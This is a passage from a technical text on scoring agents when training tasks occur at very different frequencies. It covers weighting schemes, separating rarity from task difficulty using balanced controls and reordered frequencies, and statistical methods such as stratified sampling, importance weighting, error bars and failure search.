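*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2022) applies this formula to language technology such as machine translation. Its pᵢ reflects the number of people who speak a language rather than how often the language appeared in training. The formula counts each speaker equally at τ = 1, which suits the aim of serving people, and each language equally at τ = 0, which suits serving languages. A language with a billion speakers counts 1,000 times as much as one with a million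 at τ = 1, about 32 times as much at τ = 0.5, and the same at τ = 0. METR's square-root rule has the same form, with τ = 0.5 and family size in place of pᵢ.

Intermediate values of τ are harder to justify because a value such as 0.5 does not correspond to any obvious way of drawing a task. They work best as a compromise between the two extremes or as a check on them.

### Scores by frequency band

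Evaluators can also divide the tasks into bands by training frequency and give one score per band. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019) did this for image recognition in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*. Their dataset, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with 5 to 1,280 training images each. "Many-shot" classes have more than 100 images, "medium-shot" classes have 20 to 100, and "few-shot" classes have fewer than 20.

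These bands use absolute counts, so a class with 15 images is few-shot however many images the other classes have. A test on the rarest 20% of tasks uses relative frequency, so some tasks will always fall in that group, even if the agent has practised every task thousands of times. Absolute counts are therefore more informative about how much practice an agent needs. The thresholds do not carry over to reinforcement learning, where 100 episodes may be very little practice.

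In the ten-task example, the agent averages 90% on the three most common tasks, 55% on the middle four and 20% on the three rarest. Weighting these averages by the number of tasks in each band gives the uniform score of 55%. Bands show where the agent fails, but their boundaries affect the scores. Moving the seventh task, on which the agent succeeds 40% of the time, from the middle band to the rare one raises the middle band's score from 55% to 60% and the rare band's from 20% to 25%. Both scores improve although the agent has not changed, so the evaluator should fix the boundaries before seeing any results.

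### Crafter's geometric mean

A score can also favour breadth without using training frequencies at all. Hafner (2022), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. An achievement's success rate sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks it at least once. The overall score is a geometric mean, with 1 added to every rate before averaging and subtracted again at the end:

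S = exp( (1/N) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here N is 22 and sᵢ ranges from 0 to 100. Without the added 1, a single achievement the agent never unlocks would reduce the score to zero.

Hafner uses this formula because he considers collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never to be meaningful progress, but not collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90%. A plain average would give the wood gain five times as much credit as the diamond gain. In Crafter's formula, the diamond gain adds about 13 times as much to the average logarithm as the wood gain. The formula strongly favors breadth. On ten tasks, an agent that always succeeds on three and never on the others would score 3%, while an agent that succeeds 30% of the time on every task would score 30%, even though both have a uniform score of 30%.

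In Crafter's score, the weight of each achievement depends on the agent's success rate sᵢ on that achievement. A small improvement on achievement i raises the score in proportion to 1/(1 + sᵢ), so the same improvement raises it more when the agent is bad at the achievement. The score also depends on the units. The agent whose success falls from 100% to 10% over ten tasks scores 46 out of 100 if the rates are entered as percentages, but 0.52 out of 1 if they are entered as fractions.

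Agents train on reward, which the score reflects only indirectly, and Hafner warns that this can change how they rank. Of two standard reinforcement learning agents in his results, PPO has a higher Crafter score than Rainbow (4.6% against 4.3%) but earns less reward per episode (4.2 against 5.0). The reported margins of error overlap on both measures, so this example illustrates the effect but isn't firm evidence of it.

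### The average over the worst tasks

A worst-case score depends on one task, so it is sensitive to a single odd result. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, instead averages the worst fraction q of cases. With N equally weighted tasks, it is the mean of the qN lowest success rates. If qN is not a whole number, the last task included gets partial weight. The agent in the ten-task example scores 15% on its worst 20% of tasks. It scores 18% on its worst 25%, which includes its two weakest tasks at full weight and the third weakest at half weight.

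A more general definition starts from any base weights bᵢ:

CVaR_q = the smallest value of Σ wᵢsᵢ, where the wᵢ add up to 1 and each lies between 0 and bᵢ/q

It is the lowest score that changing the weights can produce if no task may receive more than 1/q times its base weight. At q = 1 the weights cannot change, so the result is the ordinary average. With N tasks, equal base weights and q = 1/N, all the weight can go to one task, so the result is the worst-case score.

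CVaR depends heavily on the base weights. The same agent's CVaR at 20% is 15% with equal weights but 63% with training probabilities, because the eight rarest tasks together make up less than 20% of training. CVaR also depends on what counts as one case. If each case is a single episode that ends in success or failure, the CVaR at 20% is zero for any agent that fails at least 20% of the time, because the worst 20% of its episodes are all failures.

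In this example the worst 20% of tasks are also the rarest 20%, but they need not be. A rare-only test selects tasks by training frequency, before any results are seen, whereas CVaR selects them by score and so also includes common tasks that the agent does badly. With few episodes, some tasks will be among the worst only through bad luck, which makes the estimated CVaR too low on average. Evaluations on automatically generated levels also use CVaR, calculated over levels instead of tasks.

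### Arguments for and against equal weights

If people will use an agent on roughly the same mix of tasks it trained on, equal weights can misrepresent how useful it is. An agent that fails only on the rarest of the ten tasks will fail in about one of every 155 episodes, yet its uniform score is only 90%. Equal weights also overvalue improvements on rare tasks. Raising the success rate by one percentage point on the most common task produces 100 times as many extra successes as doing so on the rarest, but both changes raise the uniform score by the same amount.

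Equal weights are correct for such use only if the harm from failing a task once is inversely proportional to how often the task comes up. For the ten tasks, a failure on the rarest would have to be 100 times as harmful as a failure on the most common. For the Gridworld's 400 combinations, it would have to be 160,000 times as harmful. Some rare failures may be that serious, but harm is unlikely to track training frequency so exactly across all 400 combinations.

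The second objection is that the list of tasks is arbitrary. The examples of split tasks and METR's change of suite show how much results can depend on that list. The objection applies less to training weights, because splitting a task leaves the training-distribution score unchanged. But when a designer has simply picked the training mixture, the weights are just as arbitrary as the list.

The strongest reason for giving rare tasks more weight is that failing at them can be serious, as with the pedestrian and the car. This supports raising the weights of particular tasks according to how serious a failure would be, more than it supports weighting all tasks equally. Equal weights are a reasonable substitute when nobody can estimate how serious the failures would be and the evaluator wants rare failures to remain visible in the score.

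A task that was rare in training may also become common after a product reaches new customers, which makes the training-distribution score a poor measure of the agent's value. Equal weights offer slight protection because they minimize the maximum distance from the weights that might turn out to be right. If all use shifts to one of the ten tasks, the uniform score can still be wrong by up to 90 points, compared with 99.4 for the training-distribution score. The success rates of the individual tasks are more useful to an evaluator who expects use to change, since anyone can reweight them once the new pattern of use is known.

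## Separating the effect of rarity from difficulty and from unfamiliar combinations

An agent whose score drops sharply under uniform weights does badly on tasks that were rare in its training, but this may be because those tasks are harder. In the ten-task example, one agent's success rate falls from 100% on the most common task to 10% on the rarest, so it scores 91% under training weights and 55% under uniform weights. If a second copy of that agent practised all ten tasks equally often and ended up with the same success rates, rarity would explain none of the 36-point gap, and giving the first agent more practice on the rare tasks would probably help little.

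### Measuring difficulty with a balanced control

A balanced control is the same agent design trained on equal amounts of every task. Its success rate on task i, written bᵢ, measures how hard that task is for this design when the task isn't rare. The loss lᵢ = bᵢ − sᵢ is what the agent gives up on task i by training on the skewed mixture instead. Substituting bᵢ − lᵢ for sᵢ in the formula for the gap splits it into two parts:

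difficulty part = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N) bᵢ

rarity part = (1/N) Σ lᵢ − Σ pᵢ lᵢ

The difficulty part is the gap between the balanced control's average score under the skewed training weights and its plain average. The rarity part is the plain average loss minus the training-weighted average loss, so it is positive when losses are larger on rare tasks than on common ones. Skewed training could lower an agent's score by 20 points on every task and leave the rarity part at zero, so the losses are worth reporting next to the split.

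"Equal amounts" doesn't specify how much training the control should get. With 154 demonstrations for ten tasks, an evaluator could keep the total fixed and give each task about 15. This control measures the effect of skew at a fixed total, but it gives the common tasks less practice. Alternatively, the evaluator could give every task as many demonstrations as the most common one. This shows how the agent would do on the rare tasks with plenty of data, but it increases the total, so lower scores with the skewed data would reflect both the skew and having less data overall.

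### One robot benchmark, two different splits

Zhu and colleagues used the second design on ten simulated robot tasks. They trained both versions of their model from the same pre-trained checkpoint with the same settings. The test had 90 episodes per task. Weighting the tasks equally, rather than by their frequency in the skewed training data, lowered the score by 15.2 points after skewed training and by 12.9 points in the balanced control. The 2.3-point difference is the part due to rarity.

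Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison eight months later with the same instructions and the same number of demonstrations for each task. The same calculation on their data gives a very different result.

| | Zhu and colleagues' results | Chen and colleagues' results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap after skewed training | 15.2 points | 11.3 points |
| Difficulty part (gap of the balanced control) | 12.9 points | 4.4 points |
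| Rarity part | 2.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Rarity part as a share of the gap | 15% | 61% |

Luck in the test episodes can't explain the disagreement over difficulty. If the episodes are independent, the two difficulty parts differ by about six times the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of that difference. This assumes Chen and colleagues ran 225 episodes per task, the lower of two counts in their paper. But the rarity part in the earlier study is 2.3 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

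Much of the disagreement comes from one task, picking up the bowl next to the plate. It makes up 30% of the skewed demonstrations and 10% of a uniform test, so each percentage point of success on it adds 0.2 points to the gap. Zhu and colleagues' balanced model succeeded on this task 78.9% of the time, and Chen and colleagues' model succeeded 56.6% of the time. Using 78.9% in Chen and colleagues' later study would raise its difficulty part to 8.9 points and cut its rarity part to 2.4, almost the same as in the earlier study.

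That task has 46 demonstrations in both training sets, so its own data did not change. Yet its success rate fell to 56.7% after skewed training in one study and rose to 68.4% in the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks in a shared model can interfere with the common ones, which would explain the rise but not the fall. They also logged almost three times as many training steps for the balanced model (100,738 against 34,622), so more updates did not guarantee a better result on this task. Repeating the training several times for each dataset would show how much the difference varies from run to run.

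Percentage points also understate losses on hard tasks. In the earlier study, success on the rarest task, putting a wine bottle on a rack, fell from 11% to 0%, a total loss that counts as only 11 points. Proportions avoid this limit. After skewed training in that study, the three most common tasks kept 73% of their success rate under balanced training, and the other seven kept 34%. In the rerun, the figures were 87% and 63%. The rarer tasks therefore lost proportionally more in both studies, though the results differ on how much of the gap to attribute to rarity.

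Limits of this kind also affect Zhu and colleagues' explanation for the failures. They divided each episode into approaching the object and carrying out the rest of the task, then compared failure rates on the seven rarer tasks after skewed and balanced training. After skewed training, failures were four times as common during the approach and 1.6 times as common in the later phase, among episodes that reached it. The researchers conclude that scarce data mainly damages spatial reasoning. But the balanced model already failed often in the later phase, 88% of the time on the rarest task, so failures there had far less room to increase than failures during the approach. Even if every attempt at the later phase had failed after skewed training, the ratio would have reached only about 2.1 by the same method of averaging.

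### Rare tasks in a different kind of scene

Zhu and colleagues took their ten tasks from three parts of LIBERO. Judging by the instructions, the five most common tasks come from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object, and the five rarest come from LIBERO-Goal. The difference matters because a LIBERO-Goal scene supports several tasks, so the robot can't tell from the scene alone which one to do.

*LangForce* (2026) reports that a model shown the scene but given no instruction succeeded 90.2% of the time on Spatial and 99.6% on Object, but only 9.8% on Goal. A full model given instructions reached 97.4% on Goal, so the Goal tasks are not hard for every model. They do require the model to connect words to actions, which the common tasks in the skewed set may hardly require. Rarity and the need to follow an instruction are therefore almost impossible to separate in this benchmark. A balanced control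 captures part of the difference, but a task that depends on the instruction may also need more demonstrations to learn, in which case its difficulty makes rarity more harmful.

The two-object experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids this problem, because both tasks shared a scene and differed only in the object to fetch. Difficulty can't easily explain errors that reversed when the two objects swapped roles. The researchers also measured the bias inside the model. At a fixed set of states, with an instruction to fetch the rare object, they added up the probability that the model gave to moving towards each object:

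head-prior score = P(towards common object) / [P(towards common object) + P(towards rare object)]

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a bias towards the common object. The score rose as the imbalance grew, and hiding the parts of the image relevant to the task pushed the model further towards the common action. This suggests that the model falls back on its most practised action when it can't connect the instruction to the image.

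*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes similar failures on its own benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which pairs LIBERO's scene layouts with alternative instructions that the robot could carry out. Models tended to repeat well-learned behaviour and select objects they had often seen in training, regardless of the instruction.

It is less clear whether this bias explains the low scores on the ten-task benchmark. The five tasks that appear to share a LIBERO-Goal scene have between five and nine demonstrations each, an imbalance of less than two to one. The task with 46 demonstrations takes place in a different scene. The two-object experiment tested imbalances of up to 20 to one within a single scene, so its result may not apply to the benchmark.

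### Repeating the rare demonstrations

A task can be rare because the model seldom trains on it or because there are few different examples of it. Resampling changes how often the model trains on each task but not the examples. Zhu and colleagues tried it on the skewed set, choosing a demonstration of task j with probability proportional to nⱼ^q, where nⱼ is the number of demonstrations of that task. This is the earlier formula for weights between uniform and training frequency, with q in place of τ, so the model trains more often on rare tasks when q is lower.

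The average success rate was 26.5% with the original sampling, 25.1% at both q = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and 27.1% at q = 0.25. By calculation, q = 0.25 raises the rarest task's share of training from 3.2% to 7.9%. The 0.6-point gain over the original sampling is well within chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that repetition adds none of the variety a model needs to generalise. They did not test q = 0, which would have given every task equal practice. They also report only averages for this experiment, so losses on other tasks could have hidden a gain on the rarest ones.

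The result may not extend to reinforcement learning in a simulator, where each extra episode of a rare task can be new, with objects in different positions. There is also some evidence that repeating old experience helps there. Chan and colleagues tested R2D2, an agent that stores past experience and learns from it again, on the Playroom task of putting objects into boxes. Replaying surprising experiences more often raised its score from 51% to 61% on the uniform test and from 36% to 44% on rare objects. Because the two gains were about the same size, they are not evidence that this kind of replay helps with rarity in particular.

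### Reversing or shuffling the frequency ranks

Instead of training a balanced control, an evaluator can change which tasks are rare. Chan and colleagues did this by reversing the frequency order of the 30 tasks in Zipf's Labyrinth, where the Zipf exponent is 1. In the forward order, the six rarest tasks all involve exploring a maze. In the reversed order, the six rarest are five tasks set in rooms and one language task. The results for IMPALA are below, with scores as a fraction of human performance.

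| Order | Training distribution | Uniform | Rare-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Reversed | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The training-distribution score is higher than the uniform score by 0.24 in the original order and by 0.14 in the reversed order. If the gap arose only because the original order put the easy tasks first, reversing the order should have shrunk it much more or made it negative. Task frequency therefore seems to contribute to the gap.

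The rare-only scores appear to be evidence for the opposite, because they are no lower than the uniform scores. Chan and colleagues write that in all their environments, performance on rare scenarios is "consistently lower than in more frequent situations". IMPALA's rare-task scores in the Labyrinth are lower than its training-weighted averages but slightly higher than the plain averages of the other 24 tasks, which work out to 0.31 in the forward order and 0.30 in the reversed order.

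Differences in difficulty could reconcile the two findings. If we divide the tasks into the six most common, the 18 in the middle and the six rarest, and assume that scores within each group are unrelated to rank, the three published averages determine a score for each group. The exploration tasks, which are rarest in the forward order and most common in the reversed order, then score about 0.32 when rare and 0.59 when common. The other six score about 0.35 when rare and 0.79 when common. The middle tasks score about 0.15 in the forward order and 0.20 in the reversed order. They appear to be so hard for the agent that they pull the uniform average down to the level of the rare tasks, which hides how much rarity lowers scores.

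This is only a rough reconstruction. The most common task carries a quarter of the training weight, so one very high score there could produce similar figures. The standard errors across tasks are also large, at 0.26 for the forward training-distribution score, 0.09 for the uniform score and 0.11 for the rare-only score. Scores for each task under both orders would settle the question. The pattern also varies with the agent. An IMPALA agent with a transformer memory (a network that can look back over earlier observations) scored 0.19 on all tasks and 0.05 on rare ones in the forward order, but 0.22 on both in the reversed order.

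Reversing the frequency order removes only part of the effect of difficulty, because tasks in the middle of the list are never common in either order. If success on a task is the sum of how easy the task is and an effect of its frequency rank, averaging the gap over every possible order removes the difficulty part exactly, since each task's average training probability is 1/N. For ten tasks, ten training runs are enough if each task moves down one rank between runs and the last task moves to the top, because each task then occupies each rank once.

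A single random shuffle can leave much of the original order in place. Zhu and colleagues shuffled their ten tasks and built a new skewed set to check that their training method still worked when different tasks were common. The method still did better than ordinary training. But the three rarest tasks after the shuffle had all been among the four rarest before it, and all three appear to be LIBERO-Goal tasks. The shuffled set therefore gives little evidence of how well an agent would do on those tasks with more practice.

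*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022), a study of image classifiers, used shuffling to separate rarity from difficulty. The researchers gave the most frequent subgroup in each broad category 500 training images, the next 250, and so on down to 31. They randomised which subgroup had which rank and which images they kept, in case some subgroups or images were harder to learn. Differences in difficulty are far more likely to average out across 100 subgroups than across ten tasks.

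### When sampling changes the rest of the room

All these controls assume that a task stays the same when its probability changes. This assumption fails in the Playroom because the wrong objects change with the target. The following calculation uses a hypothetical agent, not one that Chan and colleagues measured, to show how much this could matter for the lifting task.

Suppose an agent knows only the ten most common of the 50 objects. When the instruction names an unfamiliar object, the agent rules out every object it recognises and picks at random from the rest.

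| How the other two objects are drawn | Success on an unfamiliar target |
| --- | --- |
| As in training | about 99% |
| Uniformly from all objects | 41% |
| From the ten rarest objects | 33% |

The agent and its knowledge are the same in all three rows, so the change of surroundings could in principle cause much of a drop like IMPALA's in the lifting task.

Elimination could also affect what the agent learns. If it earns nearly full reward on rare targets without knowing their names, learning them would add little reward. A low score in a room full of rare objects would then reflect a real gap in knowledge, partly caused by the skewed choice of the other objects during training. More episodes with rare targets might not close that gap if the other objects stayed familiar.

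At test time, an evaluator can choose the target separately from its surroundings by testing common and rare targets among common objects, then again among rare objects. The difference in score between common and rare targets in the same kind of room shows the effect of the target's frequency. Changing the room while keeping the target fixed shows the effect of the surroundings. The evaluator should also run the four tests on a control agent trained on all objects equally often, since some objects may be hard to tell apart however much practice an agent has had.

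A robot's surroundings can affect what it does even when the instruction is clear. In LIBERO-Object, each task pairs its target with its own set of other objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) kept the starting scene fixed and replaced the instruction with one from another task that was possible in the same scene. The robot model completed the instructed task in 28% of these episodes, the task that normally went with the scene in 30%, and neither in 42%. Testing only the usual pairings would not have shown how much success depended on them.

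Researchers can also study the frequency of surroundings on its own. Chen and colleagues kept the instruction, target and goal the same and varied the other objects, with between five and 50 demonstrations per scene. Success generally fell as the scenes became rarer, but the scenes also differed in complexity, so difficulty may again account for part of the fall. They describe a balanced dataset with 50 demonstrations of each scene, but they compare two training methods only on the skewed dataset and report no results for a model trained on the balanced one.

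### Combinations the agent never practised

The Playroom's putting task complicates this further. The room contains three objects and two places to put them, and the agent earns a reward only if it puts the object named in the instruction in the named place. Chan and colleagues trained the agent on three kinds of task at once: lifting an object, putting it near the named place, and putting it on or in that place. Lifting covered all 50 objects, with a Zipf exponent of 2, but the two putting tasks covered only the ten most common.

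The agent had therefore lifted the other 40 objects, some only rarely, but had never had to put them anywhere. To do so in the test, it had to combine what it knew about an object with what it knew about putting. Researchers call this systematic or compositional generalisation.

In training, IMPALA scored 98.7% on putting the ten practised objects. It scored 62% when all 50 objects were equally likely and 49% on the ten rarest. Four-fifths of the targets in this uniform test are held-out tasks, meaning that the agent was never asked to put those objects in training. The uniform tests of lifting and of the Gridworld are different because every target in them was possible in training.

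If IMPALA still scored 98.7% on the practised objects in the uniform test, its overall 62% implies about 54% on the 30 objects of medium frequency. Success would then fall by about 45 points from the practised objects to the middle group, but by only five more from the middle group to the rarest ten. This suggests that the missing combinations matter a great deal, but doesn't prove it, because the objects that the agent practised putting were also the ten it had seen most often.

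An earlier study gives a rough idea of how an agent handles combinations missing from its training when there is no deliberate skew. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained an agent to lift a set of objects and to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time. In a simpler version with ten objects, where the agent practised putting only three, it scored 99% in training but 63% on the other seven. This kind of agent can therefore handle unfamiliar combinations in some conditions, but they can cause a large drop even without skew. IMPALA's 62% could come from skew, unfamiliar combinations or both, and the studies differ in too many ways to subtract one result from the other.

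The raw score on rare objects was lower for putting (49%) than for lifting (59%), but random guessing would also succeed less often at putting. An agent that put a random object in a random place would be right one time in six, compared with one in three for lifting. After correcting for chance, both scores are about 39%, so the raw gap doesn't show that the need to combine skills made putting harder. But the lifting task has a steeper skew, so its rare objects are much rarer, which could lower its score enough to hide any extra difficulty in putting.

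Training two more agents would separate these causes. One would practise lifting all 50 objects equally often but putting only ten of them, so any remaining drop would come from the missing combinations and from differences between the objects. The other would keep the skew but practise putting all 50, so no combination in the test would be entirely new. An evaluator who cannot train either can still measure how well the existing agent lifts the rare objects. If it often fails to lift the right one, its failures at putting are weak evidence of whether it can combine skills.

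## How many episodes to run and how to estimate performance on rare tasks

Test episodes drawn from the training distribution seldom include enough rare tasks to measure performance on them. In Zipf's Gridworld, for example, the 16 rare map-object combinations together come up about once in 18,000 training episodes. Chan and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 episodes for each test. By calculation, 1,000 episodes drawn as in training would contain none of the 16 rare combinations about 95% of the time, and would cover only about 88 of the 400 combinations on average. A 95% chance of seeing at least one rare combination would require about 55,000 episodes.

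An evaluator who controls the test should sample the rare tasks directly, as Chan and colleagues did. If the only episodes available come from the training distribution, for example in logs of past runs, the evaluator has to reweight them.

### Importance weighting and effective sample size

Suppose the episodes come from a distribution with probabilities pᵢ, and the evaluator wants the score under weights qᵢ. Multiplying and dividing each term by pᵢ gives

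S = Σ qᵢ sᵢ = Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ) sᵢ

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn with probabilities pᵢ, with each result weighted by rᵢ = qᵢ/pᵢ. The evaluator can therefore multiply each episode's result by its task's rᵢ and average the products over all n episodes. This importance-weighted estimate is correct on average if pᵢ is above zero for every task with a positive qᵢ.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in a single run if the weights are very uneven. In the Gridworld, reweighting from the training distribution to the uniform one gives the most common combination a weight of about 0.006 and the rarest a weight of about 1,019. In a run of 1,000 episodes, a single success on the rarest combination would add 1.02 to the estimate, though the score can only range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes keeps the estimate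 within that range but introduces a small bias.

Effective sample size measures how much information the uneven weights leave. If every result has the same variance v, a weighted average of the results has variance v Σr² / (Σr)², where the sums run over episodes. A plain average of m results has variance v/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σr)² / Σr²

For a large sample, the effective sample size is close to n divided by the mean squared weight, which is Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ. In the Gridworld that mean is about 131, so 1,000 training-distribution episodes give about as much precision as eight uniform ones. At IMPALA's uniform score of 69%, the standard error would be about 17 points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,000 uniform episodes.

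Calculating the effective sample size from the sampled weights can greatly overstate it, because the tasks with the largest weights are usually missing from the sample. If all 1,000 episodes happened to use the most common combination, their weights would be equal and the formula would return 1,000. Evaluators should use the known task probabilities where they have them.

Uniform episodes are almost as poor for estimating the training-distribution score. After reweighting, 1,000 of them give an estimate about as precise as 14 episodes drawn directly from the training distribution. Drawing half the episodes from each distribution works much better. Each combination then comes up at least half as often as it would under either distribution alone, so no weight exceeds 2. For either score, 1,000 of these episodes are then at least as informative as 500 drawn directly from that score's distribution.

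### Stratified sampling step by step

An evaluator who can choose the task for each episode doesn't have to leave the counts to chance. Stratified sampling fixes them in advance:

1. List the tasks, or divide them into groups (strata).
2. Choose a number of episodes nᵢ for each one.
3. Run the episodes and calculate the success rate ŝᵢ for each task.
4. Multiply each ŝᵢ by its task weight wᵢ and add up the results.

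If episodes are independent, the estimate has variance

Var = Σ wᵢ² sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) / nᵢ

and its square root is the standard error. To calculate this from data, replace sᵢ with ŝᵢ and divide by nᵢ − 1 instead of nᵢ. The formula also works for a group of tasks if each episode draws a fresh task from the group, but the evaluator then cannot change the weights within the group later.

The evaluator applies the weights only at the last step, so one set of results is enough to calculate the training-distribution, uniform and rare-only scores. The table compares 1,000 episodes sampled from the training distribution with 100 episodes of each task, using the earlier agent whose success rate falls from 100% on the most common of ten tasks to 10% on the rarest. In both cases, the evaluator averages the results within each task before applying the weights.

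| Score | True value | Standard error, drawn as in training | Standard error, 100 per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-distribution | 91% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Uniform | 55% | 3.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Rare-only (two tasks) | 15% | 9.2 points | 2.5 points |

Running the same number of episodes on each task gives a slightly more precise estimate even of the training-distribution score, but only because this agent never fails the most common task. The 100 episodes of that task make up 64.5% of the score's weight. If the agent succeeded on it 90% of the time, the standard error with equal counts would rise to 2.0 points, and sampling tasks from the training distribution would be more precise.

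### Dividing episodes between tasks

For a fixed total number of episodes, the variance of one weighted score is smallest when nᵢ, the number of episodes on task i, is proportional to wᵢ√(sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)), where wᵢ is the task's weight and sᵢ is its success rate. A task should therefore get more episodes when its weight is larger or its results are less predictable. If some tasks take longer to run, the evaluator should also divide by the square root of the time per episode.

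The success rates are unknown before the test, so the evaluator has to guess them or run a small pilot. For the uniform score in the example, knowing them exactly would reduce the standard error only from 1.3 points to 1.2. The evaluator would then assign no episodes to the most common task, because the agent always succeeds there. If the agent never fails a task in the pilot, the evaluator could mistakenly assign that task no episodes too, so every task needs a minimum number of episodes regardless of the pilot results.

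In the Gridworld, running three episodes of each combination would take 1,200 episodes and give the uniform score a standard error of at most 1.4 points. Adding 50 episodes for each of the 16 rare combinations would bring the total to 2,000, including 848 rare episodes. Collecting that many rare episodes by sampling as in training would take about 15 million episodes. A precise training-distribution score would also require more episodes of the common combinations, since the most common one alone makes up 39% of that score's weight.

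### The bound when no failures appear

The variance formula gives a standard error of zero when every episode succeeds, although the agent may still fail sometimes. A better summary is the highest failure rate that would plausibly have produced no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 episodes without a failure and 26% after ten (the approximation gives 30%).

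The bound applies only to the distribution the episodes came from. If an agent has no failures in 1,000 training-distribution episodes of the Gridworld, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. Failing on all 16 rare combinations would produce a failure rate of only about 0.0055% on that distribution, far below the bound.

Separate bounds for many tasks also need adjusting. With ten tasks, the chance that at least one true failure rate lies above its 95% bound can be as high as 40%. For 95% confidence that all ten bounds hold, the bound for a task with no failures in n episodes is about 5.3/n.

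### Few tasks, few training runs and error bars

An error bar describes how much a score would vary if someone repeated the test, so it depends on what would change in the repeat. The evaluator might run new episodes of the same tasks, choose new tasks of the same kind, or train the agent again from a different random start, known as a seed. With M training runs, N tasks and K episodes of each task in each run, the variance of a uniform average is roughly

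V(run)/M + V(task)/N + V(run × task)/(MN) + V(episode)/(MNK)

The third term covers tasks that suit one training run better than another. Only the last term gets smaller when the evaluator adds episodes.

A claim about one trained agent on a fixed list of tasks needs only the last term. The ten-task agent's uniform score then has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the ten tasks represent a larger population of tasks, the standard error is nearly 10 points, because the agent's success rate differs so much between tasks. Running 10,000 episodes of each task instead of 100 would cut the first standard error to 0.13 points but hardly change the second.

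Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the second reading for language models and treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. He splits the variance of a score into variation between questions and randomness in the answers to each one. In his example, the model's true success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

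Under the same assumption, the standard error for the Gridworld's 16 rare combinations is 12.5 points with one episode each, 7.9 with ten and 7.2 with an unlimited number. Even 7.2 is too low if results on the same map tend to be similar, because the 16 combinations come from only four maps. If results were identical within each map, the standard error with unlimited episodes would be 14 points. The agent's starting position on each map is also fixed, so repeated episodes of one combination differ only because of the agent's random choices.

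For related questions, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which first add up the deviations from the average within each cluster:

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ over clusters (Σ within cluster (s − s̄))² ]

On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering by passage raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, so four maps are not enough.

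The number of tasks also limits comparisons between agents. When two models answer the same n questions, Miller gives the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect as

δ = 2.8 √[ (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n ]

Here ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between the models, and σ²_A and σ²_B measure the randomness in each model's answers. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 lowers δ from 13.2 points to 7.5. The formula gives a lower limit of 6.6 points with unlimited repeats. Under the same assumptions, δ could not fall below 23 points with 16 tasks, and detecting a three-point difference would take about 970 questions even with no randomness in the answers.

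Making the agent always take its most probable action would remove that randomness, but Miller advises against the equivalent change in language models because it alters the system being tested and can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, that variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

A claim about a training method, rather than one trained agent, also needs several training runs. Chan and colleagues recommend at least three, but three can still leave a lot of uncertainty. In the Playroom's putting task, IMPALA with a transformer memory scored 59% on the uniform test in the median run, and the other two runs each differed from that by at least 30 points. The standard error from chance variation over 1,000 episodes is only about 1.6 points, and more episodes would not have narrowed the spread between runs.

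### Searching for failures in agents

Estimating a very low failure rate by ordinary sampling can take more resources than training the agent. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) notes that confirming a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. For 95% confidence, it takes about 3/ε episodes, all without failure. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, a vehicle manufacturer would therefore need about 300 million accident-free miles of testing.

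Uesato and colleagues studied two simulated agents, one that drives a car and one that keeps a humanoid upright. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough data for training a failure predictor, so the researchers used data from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were more frequent. The predictor estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition, such as the shape of the track. They used it for two purposes.

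The first is failure search, which looks for a single failure as quickly as possible. It repeatedly samples many starting conditions and tests the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure was five for the car and 33 for the humanoid, compared with about 1,000 and 110,000 under ordinary testing. The humanoid agent had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and ordinary testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of finding one failure.

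The second job is risk estimation. If p(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x and f(x) is its true failure probability, the best sampling probability is proportional to p(x)√f(x). For rare failures, this is almost the same as the rule for dividing episodes between tasks. The true f is unknown, so the method uses the predictor's estimate and then uses importance weights to correct for the changed sampling. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, it needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

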